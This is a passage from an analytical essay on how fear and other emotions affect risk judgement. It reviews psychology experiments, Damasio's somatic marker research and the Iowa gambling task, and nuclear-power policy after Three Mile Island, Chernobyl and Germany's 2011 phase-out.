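| Plain description | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Vivid description | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |

A cancer risk of one in 100,000 is ten times a risk of one in a million, so a student who cared about expected loss should have paid about ten times as much to remove it. Students who read the vivid description would pay far less than ten times as much, which supports Sunstein, but so would students who read the plain description. The plain-description group's answers imply that preventing one case of cancer is worth $71 million at the lower risk and $19 million at the higher one.

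Most of the flatness therefore appeared even without gruesome details. The details may have made it worse, but with only about twenty students in each of the four groups, the difference between 2.7 and 1.8 could easily be due to chance. Paying more to avoid a more painful death is also reasonable. The pattern of the increase would be hard to justify, since the vivid description raised payments by almost 90 per cent for the smaller risk but only about a quarter for the larger one.

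Together, the two studies are good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly when asked to price them, but weaker evidence that fear is the cause. The cause affects what a government should do. Calmer news coverage might fix the problem if strong emotion causes it, but not if most people can't feel the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000 even when they are calm. In that case, officials would do better to present the odds in a form people can use.

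### Fear against anger

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought that fear and anger would have opposite effects on how people judge risk, even though both feel bad. According to their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion comes with a characteristic view of events, which people carry over to whatever they judge next. Frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, so they see more risk, while angry people feel sure about what happened and able to do something about it, so they see less.

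Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found the contrast they had predicted between fearful and angry people. In one study, 75 students chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would save some of them for certain and the other was a gamble. Students with fearful temperaments leaned towards the safe programme and angry ones towards the gamble. In another study, 601 students estimated their own chances of good and bad events, such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic, more like happy people than fearful ones. Lerner and Keltner then induced fear or anger in a further group and found the same contrast, which is better evidence that the emotions cause the difference.

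After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Inducing fear led people to give higher estimates of risk and plan more precautions, while inducing anger had the opposite effect. Women's estimates were more pessimistic than men's, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of that gap. Fear and anger were also associated with different public policy preferences.

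This experiment is among the most relevant to technology policy because it used ordinary citizens instead of students and involved a real danger. It also used an emotional response to a national crisis, which is closer to a resident's fear of a reactor than a gloomy mood from an unrelated film.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Their paper was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. They left out the study in which Lerner and Keltner had induced emotions, so they tested whether people who tend to be fearful or angry judge risks differently, but not whether a sudden fright changes a person's judgment.

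The table shows the main effects from Lu and colleagues. Each number is the difference in people's answers associated with one extra point on the fear or anger scale, among people with equal scores on the other emotions in the analysis. Optimism was scored from −4 to +4 and willingness to gamble from 1 to 6.

| Outcome | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism, all events | −0.21 | +0.22 |
| Optimism, good events | −0.19 | +0.68 |
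| Optimism, bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Optimism, ambiguous events | −0.36 | +0.51 |
| Optimism, unambiguous events | −0.14 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to gamble on the disease | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.42 |

The first line supports Lerner and Keltner, since fear and anger have opposite effects on optimism. The effects are modest. Someone one standard deviation more fearful than average was about a fifth of a standard deviation less optimistic, and the effect of anger was even smaller. Both emotions mattered more for ambiguous events, meaning those neither clearly within people's control nor clearly beyond it, than for unambiguous ones. This also fits the theory, and a new technology is usually an ambiguous hazard.

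Two results count against the idea that fear makes people more cautious. Fearful people were no less willing than others to gamble in the disease scenario. The team cites a 2022 meta-analysis that likewise found that anger makes people take more risks, but found no effect of fear unrelated to the decision. An earlier meta-analysis did find that frightened people take fewer risks, although the effect varied greatly between studies and was larger for people with clinical anxiety. So fear probably makes some people more cautious in some situations, but researchers don't yet understand well which ones.

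The other awkward result, in the third line of the table, is that angry people were *more* pessimistic about bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, just as fearful people were. Disputes about dangerous technologies are mostly about bad events, so if this finding carried over, anger at a chemical company would make its neighbours more worried about a leak. The 2003 experiment found the opposite for terrorism. The two results are hard to compare, because the first concerns people's temperaments and the 2003 result concerns a feeling that researchers had just induced.

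The replication also complicates the idea that angry people are more optimistic about risk. Before any adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic than others, with a correlation of −0.15. Anger went with optimism only when the team compared people who were equally fearful and equally happy. Such comparisons are useful for testing a theory, but angry people in this sample also tended to be more fearful (the correlation was 0.54) and less happy. Predicting how an angry crowd at a planning meeting will judge a new plant therefore requires considering how fearful and happy people are, as well as how angry.

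Chambers (2024) published the peer reviews of the replication in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework in explaining links between emotion*. One reviewer, Max Primbs, called the replication partially successful and wanted the team to make more use of the smallest effect they had said they would care about, a correlation of 0.12. The unadjusted correlation between anger and willingness to gamble was 0.10, so a finding that counts as a success because it is statistically significant is arguably too small to matter.

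### More knowledge, more feeling

Kahan thinks emotion is a judgement about values. His main evidence that it doesn't merely fill in for missing knowledge is an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the mid-2000s he, Slovic and others surveyed more than 1,800 Americans. About 80 per cent said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet nearly 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

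The best predictor of a person's opinion was whether nanotechnology gave her a good or a bad feeling. Finucane would expect this of people who have no facts to go on. But Kahan's group found that feeling was more closely tied to opinion among people who said they knew more about nanotechnology. If feeling were a substitute for knowledge, it should have mattered less to them.

Kahan's explanation is that people need to know something about a technology before they can tell what it means for the things they value. A person who has barely heard of nanotechnology may have only a faint reaction to an unfamiliar word. Once she learns that it is a new industry whose products will end up in food and cosmetics, she can see whether she is for or against that kind of thing, and her feeling about nanotechnology reflects this. In the experimental part of the study, some participants read balanced information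 about risks and benefits. Those who favour markets and private enterprise became more positive about nanotechnology, while those who distrust industry became more negative.

The result is evidence against the simplest version of the substitution theory, in which emotion fades as people learn more facts. But the result has several other possible explanations.

Beliefs about a risk may cause feelings about it. A chemist who has read a lot about nanoparticles and concluded that they damage the lungs will feel bad about them for that reason. Her feeling and her opinion will match closely because both follow from what she has read. Someone who knows nothing about nanoparticles lacks this shared basis, so his feeling and opinion will match less closely. On this account, informed people's emotions summarize their analysis, which is close to the old economic view that Kahan rejects.

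Feelings may appear to influence informed people's risk judgments more strongly only because informed people give steadier answers. People who have never thought about nanotechnology may pick their answers almost at random, which would weaken any correlation between their feelings and their risk judgments.

Strong feelings could also lead people to learn about nanotechnology, instead of the other way round. People who love new gadgets, or who loathe the chemical industry, are more likely to have read about it. And since the survey relied on people's own reports of how much they had heard, some of those counted as informed may have been confident without knowing much.

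Giving participants balanced information avoids the last two of these problems, because they didn't choose whether to read it. The result is good evidence that facts alone won't bring people's opinions closer together. It is less clearly evidence about emotion, since people might interpret facts to suit their politics without feeling much. A better test would randomly assign who receives the information, measure how their feelings changed, and check whether this happened before their opinions changed.

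Kahan's result is compatible with the Australian experiment, although the two may seem to conflict. Students in that experiment linked risk and benefit more tightly when they had less time to think, but having less time is different from knowing less. An expert in a hurry may rely on a feeling developed over many years, while a beginner may still have only a vague impression of a subject after thinking about it for an hour.

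### When a changed judgement is a mistake

An experiment can show that fear raises people's estimates of risk, but calling the higher estimates a distortion requires a benchmark. A rough one exists for terrorism after 2001. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that Americans in Lerner's surveys put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack in the next year at 20 per cent. For this to be right, attacks would have had to directly affect about 57 million people. "Directly affected" might include having a flight cancelled, but 20 per cent is far too high on any natural reading. The same people put the risk to the "average American" at 48 per cent. The two figures can't both be right, because the average of everyone's own risk is the average American's risk.

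Frightened people and angry people both overestimated the danger, but anger lowered people's estimates and so brought them closer to the truth. This was luck, because anger would also have lowered the estimates if a second wave of attacks had been coming, and then the frightened people would have been more accurate.

The same thing happens with money. Earlier research found that angry people gamble more than frightened ones even when the stakes are real, as *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) notes. Lerner and Rebecca Ferrer of the National Institutes of Health later found that anger paid off, at least for men, in a computerised gambling game, according to Harvard Gazette's *In touch with our emotions, finally* (2025). Whether anger makes players richer depends on whether the game's payouts reward bold play.

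Nobody knows the exact risks of a new technology. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of a serious reactor accident is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. If frightened people in an experiment say 5 per cent and calm people say 1 per cent, the results can't show which group is mistaken. But if the fear came from something unrelated to reactors, such as a horror film, they do show that at least one group's answer depended on something irrelevant, which is a fault by almost any standard. The same conclusion doesn't follow if the fear came from reading about past accidents.

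Even when fear raises people's estimate of a risk, it may not be the main reason they support a strict policy. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, points out that few researchers had tested which emotion makes the public want tougher measures against terrorism, though they often assumed it was fear. She suspects that anger matters more in countries where attacks are rare. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes experiments in which anger affected political attitudes in general more than fear did. Alan Lambert, a psychologist at the university, told its news service that anger is one of the few emotions that push people to approach a problem. If he is right, researchers could correctly find that fear makes people think AI or nuclear power is more dangerous and still be wrong about why they vote for strict rules, because anger at the companies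 might explain more of the vote.

Regulators also work under different conditions from the people in these experiments. A student with 5.2 seconds to rate pesticides can't look anything up and has no reason to care whether she is right. An official at an environmental agency has months and a staff of toxicologists, and must give reasons that a court may examine. This should weaken the effect of a passing mood. But a mood in a laboratory lasts for minutes, while residents near a leaking dump may be afraid for years and phone the official every week. Fear's influence on policy could be smaller or much larger than the experiments suggest, and only the record of actual regulations can settle which.

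## Whether people can decide well without feeling

Fear can raise or lower people's estimates of a risk, but that doesn't show that they would make important decisions better without it, or without any feeling at all. Antonio Damasio studied people who were still intelligent and well informed after damage to part of the brain but had become emotionally flat, and he found that they made terrible decisions. Roeser and others who defend emotion rely on his work, so their case depends partly on how well it has held up.

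### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had surgery to remove a benign tumour and the frontal-lobe tissue it had damaged. Elliot recovered physically and was as clever and articulate as before, but he now needed prompting to get ready for work. If he had a client's papers to sort, he might read one all day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. He lost his job, and then lost all his savings after going into business with a disreputable partner against his friends' warnings. He also went through two divorces.

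Damasio expected tests to reveal some intellectual defect, but Elliot kept passing them. His IQ was in the superior range. He made sensible estimates from limited knowledge, the kind needed to guess how many giraffes live in New York City. He could think of as many solutions to a social problem as other people could, and he predicted consequences well. He did very well in a standard interview on moral reasoning. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

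Elliot told the story of his ruin so calmly that Damasio thought he was suffering more than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such subjects had once moved him strongly but no longer did. By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with similar brain damage, and all of them made bad decisions and had flat emotions.

This is a correlation, and the damage may have harmed feeling and choosing separately, just as a stroke can take away both speech and the use of a hand. Elliot had also lost much of the tissue deep in his right frontal lobe, so we can't tell from his case which part of the damage mattered. Damasio needed a mechanism linking feeling to choosing, and a way to test it.

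### Signals from the body

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, sets out the mechanism. In simplified form it has four steps:

1. Someone makes a choice, it turns out badly, and she has an emotional reaction that includes changes in her body, such as a racing heart.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
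3. When a similar situation comes up, the link reactivates the bodily state, or the brain imitates it without involving the rest of the body. This signal is the somatic marker, from the Greek word for body.
4. The marker makes an option seem bad before she has finished reasoning about it. She drops it and thinks about the others. A marker from a good experience draws her towards an option in the same way.

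A person may notice the marker as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing. For instance, an engineer who has lived through a burst pipe might feel uneasy about a drawing before she can say what is wrong with it.

Damasio thinks markers aid calculation rather than replace it, by reducing the options to a manageable number for "logic-based, cost-benefit analyses". Without markers, all the options look much alike, and a person may deliberate for hours, as Elliot did over the filing. Sunstein could accept this and still want officials to do the cost-benefit analysis.

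Philosophers sometimes change Damasio's findings when they summarize them. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser writes that people with damage to the amygdala lose their emotions and can no longer make concrete practical and moral judgements. The amygdala is part of Damasio's proposed circuit, and patients with damage there do have trouble with his gambling test. But Elliot and the patients in the original gambling study had damage to the frontal lobes. Elliot also made perfectly good moral judgements when Damasio's team asked for them, but failed when he had to choose something in his own life.

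### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group designed a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to reproduce this failure in the laboratory. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994), each player received $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Players turned over one card at a time from any deck and tried to make as much money as possible. Every card won the player some money, but some also carried a penalty. The game stopped after 100 cards, though nobody told the players in advance.

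| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while because they paid more, and then moved to C and D. The seven patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, including a man known as E.V.R., started the same way but kept going back to A and B. After a large loss, they avoided the deck for a few turns and then returned to it. They lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

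Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, even though several had poor memories, so brain damage in general was not the cause. E.V.R. played again a month later, again the next day, and once more after six months, but he never improved.

In a follow-up study, *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the group measured tiny changes in sweating in seven patients and twelve healthy controls during the game. The controls began to sweat slightly more in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated normally when they lost money but showed no such reaction beforehand. Damasio interpreted the early sweating as a sign of the marker.

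### What the players knew

In 1997 the Iowa group went further and reported that healthy players chose well before they knew which decks were good. The researchers stopped the game every ten cards or so and asked players to tell them everything they knew about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such a broad question would miss much of what players knew, because people may not mention an idea they are unsure of.

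Twenty students played with the original questions and got much the same results as the Iowa group. Another 20 answered detailed questions, such as how much they expected to win or lose on average from each deck. From the first round of questions, after only 20 cards, most of this second group could identify a deck that had served them well so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice, and if anything, the students' answers showed a better grasp of the decks than their play did.

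Early in the game, though, the deck with the best record was often one of the $100 decks, so players who knew which deck had done best so far did not necessarily know which decks win in the long run. In a later reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that by card 50 at least 80 per cent of the students knew that the $50 decks were better. The Iowa group had estimated that hunches first appeared at about card 50, and its evidence of extra sweating before then was not statistically significant. Healthy players may therefore have been sweating because they knew a deck was dangerous.

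Sweating is also an ambiguous signal. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which other researchers changed the cards so that the good decks had the bigger swings in payoff. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. The Iowa group suggested that this sweating reflected a positive marker. That is possible, but then a player would need another signal to decide whether to take the card.

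Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that their theory had never depended on unconscious knowledge. Its main claim is that emotional signals help people act on what they know. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, so knowledge alone was not enough for them to choose well.

Maia and McClelland explain these patients differently. According to the schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first eight cards of deck B each win $100 with no penalty. To play well, people have to abandon a deck that won them money at first, and patients with this kind of damage have trouble dropping any habit that used to be rewarded. When the neuropsychologists Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients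 played about as well as healthy people.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need somatic markers to choose well under uncertainty. The payoffs in the reordered game were just as uncertain, so patients without markers should have done badly at it too. Bechara and colleagues reply that dropping a habit requires an emotional stop signal. If so, feeling helps people change course when things go wrong, which is a useful role but a much smaller one than Damasio first proposed. Even that role is uncertain, because the brain may be able to send a stop signal directly to the areas that select actions, without using the body or a simulation of it.

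Maia and McClelland accept that they have not disproved the theory. Disproving it would be difficult, because a researcher who finds no bodily reaction can always suppose that the brain simulated one. Dunn and Lawrence, in a critical 2006 review, observe that the evidence comes largely from this one game, whereas Bechara's group says it comes mainly from patients like Elliot. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, says the theory holds that emotion comes before conscious knowledge and contributes to it. The results from the students Maia and McClelland tested give little support to that order.

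### A bet that favours the unemotional

Damasio and Bechara also worked on an experiment in which patients with impaired emotions did better than everyone else. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. Participants who declined kept the dollar, while those who invested handed it over and the experimenter tossed a coin. They got nothing back on heads and $2.50 on tails.

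- **Keep the dollar:** $1.00 for certain.
- **Invest it:** 50% × $0 + 50% × $2.50 = $1.25 on average.

Someone who always invests can expect to finish with $25 instead of $20. She will end up with less than $20 only if she wins seven or fewer of the 20 tosses, and the chance of that is about 13 per cent.

| Group | Rounds invested | After a loss | After a win | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
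| 15 patients with damage in emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The investment rates are better evidence than the final amounts, which exaggerate the patients' advantage because their coin tosses were lucky. At the rates in the table, the first group could expect to finish with about $24.20 and the healthy group with about $22.90. The seven comparison patients had unlucky tosses and could have expected about $23.

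By the standard of expected value, the healthy participants' decisions were distorted. A dislike of risk, which could be defended as a legitimate preference, might explain why they often kept their dollar. It doesn't explain why they invested less after a loss, because the result of one coin toss doesn't affect the next.

All 15 patients in the first group had done badly on the Iowa task. The difference is probably that a loss gives the player new information in the card game but not in the coin game. Nobody knows the card game's payoffs, so a player who quickly stops caring about a painful loss will repeat her mistakes. The coin game's odds are known from the start, so a player who is upset by a loss will turn down good bets. Shiv and colleagues mention this contrast between known and unknown odds but did not test whether it was the cause.

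Another possibility is that the patients just like to gamble, which would help them in the coin game and hurt them in the card game. But in a version of the card game where the penalties came first and the rewards later, the immediate penalties seemed to put the patients off, which doesn't fit a love of risk. A coin that paid only $1.50 would be a good test. Investing a dollar would then return 75 cents on average, so patients who were calculating well would keep the dollar, while patients who liked to gamble would still invest it.

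Volz and Hertwig (2016) conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their value depends on how well they fit the environment. Regulators sometimes know the odds and sometimes don't. An official who approves a vaccine after large trials knows them fairly well, and her distress over one bad reaction may mislead her, as losing a dollar misled the healthy investors. The first regulator of a new type of reactor is closer to the card player, who didn't know the odds, and feeling may help her decide.

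But a technology with rare, catastrophic accidents resembles deck B in particular. Healthy players had no painful memory of deck B until they turned over the $1,250 penalty. If markers come from past outcomes, they can do little to help people avoid a kind of disaster that has never happened. Fear of such a disaster must come from somewhere else, such as an argument, a film or a comparison with an older technology, and the evidence from Damasio's patients is of little use in judging whether to trust that fear.

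### Whether experts are free of feeling

Kahan criticises the assumption, common among people who want experts to make the decisions, that experts are less emotional than the public. He describes it as a belief that experts' judgements are "free of emotion's distorting impact". Research on toxicologists, who study poisons, gives his criticism some support.

*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2004) describes a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society. They quickly rated how good or bad 30 chemicals, including benzene, aspirin and dioxin, seemed to them. They then judged the risk from exposure to less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At that dose, every chemical should have seemed about equally safe. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the risk higher for the chemicals they felt worse about,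 with a median correlation of −0.50 between good feeling and judged risk.

Some of this may be sound professional judgement. A toxicologist who believes that no dose of a carcinogen is completely safe, or who thinks regulators have set a limit too high, has reason to rate benzene riskier than aspirin even at a tiny dose. Her bad feeling about benzene could come from her knowledge. But this is unlikely to explain the pattern in nearly all the toxicologists.

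Toxicologists also disagree among themselves. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government held different views, and that the profession was sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Training or loyalty to an employer could explain these differences as easily as emotion could. Either way, a government that hands a decision to experts also chooses which experts' leanings to rely on.

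Some people rely on feeling less than others. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked Swedish adults to rate 64 activities, from skydiving to playing chess. Activities rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, which is the usual sign of the affect heuristic. The link was just as strong when separate groups rated the risks and the benefits (a correlation of −0.86) as when the same people rated both (−0.85). In a second study, with university students, the link was weaker in those who were better at catching and correcting their first, intuitive answers. If this is also true of professionals, an agency might do better to look for people who do this well than to assume that anyone with a doctorate does.

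AI specialists have no long record of accidents from which to calculate risk, and some, including Jack Clark, have said they are frightened. Neither his fear nor another specialist's calm determines whether their estimates of the danger are right.

### Measuring without feeling, choosing without feeling

These studies of individuals give some reason to doubt that an official who felt nothing could make good decisions, but they don't show that she needs fear. Elliot had lost pleasant reactions as well as unpleasant ones, so we can't tell which loss harmed his decisions. In one of Damasio's anecdotes that does concern fear, a patient with ventromedial damage was driving on an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered that he shouldn't brake, and he drove calmly across the ice.

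The studies also don't rule out having one government body measure a risk and another decide what to do about it. If anything, Elliot's test results suggest this could work. He could estimate quantities, list options and predict consequences, which is much of what a risk assessor does, but he failed at choosing among the options, which would be a minister's job.

But assessors must also choose which harms to count before they can measure anything. Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents, a much easier choice of the same kind.

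## Whether fear has produced bad rules for earlier technologies

Judging whether fear has led governments to make worse rules requires real cases. It isn't enough to know that individuals may choose badly when they feel nothing and may misjudge the odds when they are frightened. Each case raises four questions: whether fear rose, whether it caused the decision, what harm the decision did, and what would have happened otherwise. The last is usually the hardest to answer. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, for example, so researchers have to model it, and most of their disagreements are about the model.

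Nuclear power offers the most evidence. The dates of its accidents are known and utilities keep records for every plant, so economists can compare what happened before and after an accident.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant because equipment failed and operators made errors, and part of its core melted. Two days later, when people feared a full meltdown, the newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". It did not get much worse, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation from the accident than they get from natural sources in two days.

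American utilities began to back out of nuclear power five years before the rise in fear that many people believe finished the industry. By the end of September 1974, they had deferred 70 reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, describe economic problems that US nuclear power faced apart from the accident. Until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities ordered plants expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks, it fell to about 3 per cent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but in 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed above that target until at least 1984. Interest rates reached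 about 20 per cent around the time of the accident, which made it more expensive to finance plants that take a decade to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had had no comparable accident. The last American reactor order came in 1978, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident.

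The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected the utilities' own reasons for cancelling 100 reactors, the total through the end of 1982. The utilities often gave more than one reason.

| Reason the utilities gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | about half |
| Trouble raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) |
| Changing rules and licensing delays | 37 (never the only reason) |
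| Other ways of generating power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

The agency warned that a stated reason might not be the real one, and that new rules could also do damage indirectly, by making a plant slower and more expensive to build until coal looked cheaper or the money ran out. After the accident, regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required an approved evacuation plan for every plant. Some reactors in the table's other rows may therefore belong partly in the regulatory row.

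The best evidence that the accident mattered concerns reactors that were already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, count only three that utilities abandoned during construction before the accident, and 32 between 1980 and 1984. A utility that abandons a building site may have to write off hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than it loses by cancelling a reactor that exists only on paper, but Hultman and Koomey's 40 per cent counts both decisions equally. There were also surplus power stations between 1980 and 1984, and interest rates were at record levels early in that period, so the accident can't explain all 32 cancellations.

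Poberejsky and Gex make a much larger claim. They build an artificial United States from a weighted mix of other countries, chosen so that it tracks the real one until 1979, and compare the two afterwards. The real country has about 200 fewer reactors than the artificial one, and they use nuclear patents to estimate how powerful the missing reactors would have been. They conclude that with these reactors, nuclear power would now supply 94 per cent of American electricity instead of 18 per cent, and cleaner air would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths. The direction of the result is believable but its size is not, because each step adds an assumption and few other countries had both America's surplus of power stations and its cheap coal.

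Fear may have helped raise the cost of nuclear plants even before the Three Mile Island accident, so blaming rising costs rather than the accident does not rule out fear as the main cause. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. In the 1970s, many leading environmentalists openly preferred coal. In 1976, three years before the accident, California stopped approving new nuclear sites until the waste problem could be solved.

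Not all of the added cost was wasted. The accident revealed real faults in how operators were trained and how plants warned them of trouble, and Koomey and Hultman think some tightening of the rules was clearly justified. By the standard of expected loss, the distortion is only the amount by which the rules' cost exceeded the value of the safety they added, and nobody has measured that convincingly. Fear probably kept some plants from opening, but it is a much poorer explanation of why utilities stopped ordering new ones.

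### Who made use of Chernobyl

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. It released radioactive material for about nine days, and rain deposited some of it as far away as Wales and Norway. The growth of nuclear power then slowed sharply around the world, mostly in democracies. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) asked whether the coal, oil and gas industries had exploited the fear.

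They found that fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional candidates after the accident. After 1986, but not before, a given member of Congress who received more of this money also voted against nuclear power more often. Newspapers with a lot of fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles than other newspapers. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more than others about other public safety questions, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

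This is some of the best evidence that interested parties use fear as a tool, since it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives from a speech. But it doesn't prove that the money changed votes, because coal companies would also have donated to a congresswoman who had already turned against nuclear power because of Chernobyl.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through dirtier air, but they warn readers not to take the figure literally, and they could not quantify the meltdowns that the unbuilt reactors might have had. They also found that utilities kept old plants running past their planned retirement because they built so few new ones. Old plants have more accidents, so this effect should concern even people who are terrified of reactors.

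### Germany closes its reactors

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Three days later, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suspended the extensions her government had granted to German reactors' operating lives the previous autumn. Within three months, the government committed to closing all the reactors by 2022. About half of the country's nuclear capacity shut down that year.

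Fear explains the timing of Merkel's decision much better than it explains the policy. She made the decision in three days, before anybody had established what went wrong in Japan. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and her reprieve for the reactors had lasted only a few months. Her party also faced an important state election two weeks after the accident. Merkel said that she had accepted the small remaining risk of a disaster because she thought it would not happen in a technically advanced country, and that the accident in Japan had changed her mind. A calm person could have given that reason, but it is not very strong. German reactors did not face tsunamis, and the government's own reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that they had better protection against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had.

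Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost. They trained a model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and grid limits. They then ran the model with the closed reactors switched back on and compared the results with what had happened. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The published version lowers the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also uses hourly data and finds avoidable deaths and emissions.

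The estimated deaths are a strong argument against the policy, since no German reactor has killed anywhere near that many people. But the model compares the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running, and under the 2002 law several of them would have closed within the decade anyway. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of the harm done by giving up nuclear power, though it overstates the harm added by the fear of 2011.

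Another objection is that the deaths came from coal smoke, and the government could have closed the reactors while also setting stricter limits on coal plants or closing the dirtiest ones first. The deaths therefore resulted from two decisions together, closing the reactors and not restricting coal further. A defender of the phase-out can say that only the second was a mistake, although a government that closes 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in a year has a strong incentive to keep burning coal.

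Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the chance or the cost of an accident. A break-even calculation, of the kind Sunstein recommends when probabilities are uncertain, can show roughly how large the overestimate would have to be. The calculation here assumes that the policy kept ten reactors shut and uses two possible costs for a major accident. The smaller is roughly the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, and the larger is invented.

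- **An accident costs €200 billion:** the closures pay for themselves if ten reactors would have at least a 1.5 to 4 per cent chance of an accident each year, or one accident in every 250 to 670 years of a single reactor's operation.
- **An accident costs €2 trillion:** the chance need be only 0.15 to 0.4 per cent a year, or one accident in every 2,500 to 6,700 reactor-years.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. If we use the smaller estimate of an accident's cost, the closures would break even only if German reactors were at least ten times as dangerous as the world average, which includes a Soviet design that no German plant used. If we use the larger estimate, the closures come close to breaking even, provided their yearly cost was at the bottom of the range. Jarvis and colleagues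 are therefore right unless an accident in Germany would have been many times more expensive than Fukushima. That could be true in a densely populated country if the wind was unfavourable, but supporters of the closures would have to argue for it.

The calculation also leaves out reasons for opposing nuclear power that have little to do with accidents. Germany has no permanent store for its most dangerous waste. Reactors are expensive, and the technology that makes their fuel can also make material for bombs. Some people object to any energy source that leaves waste for future generations to guard. A person can oppose nuclear power for all of these reasons without feeling afraid.

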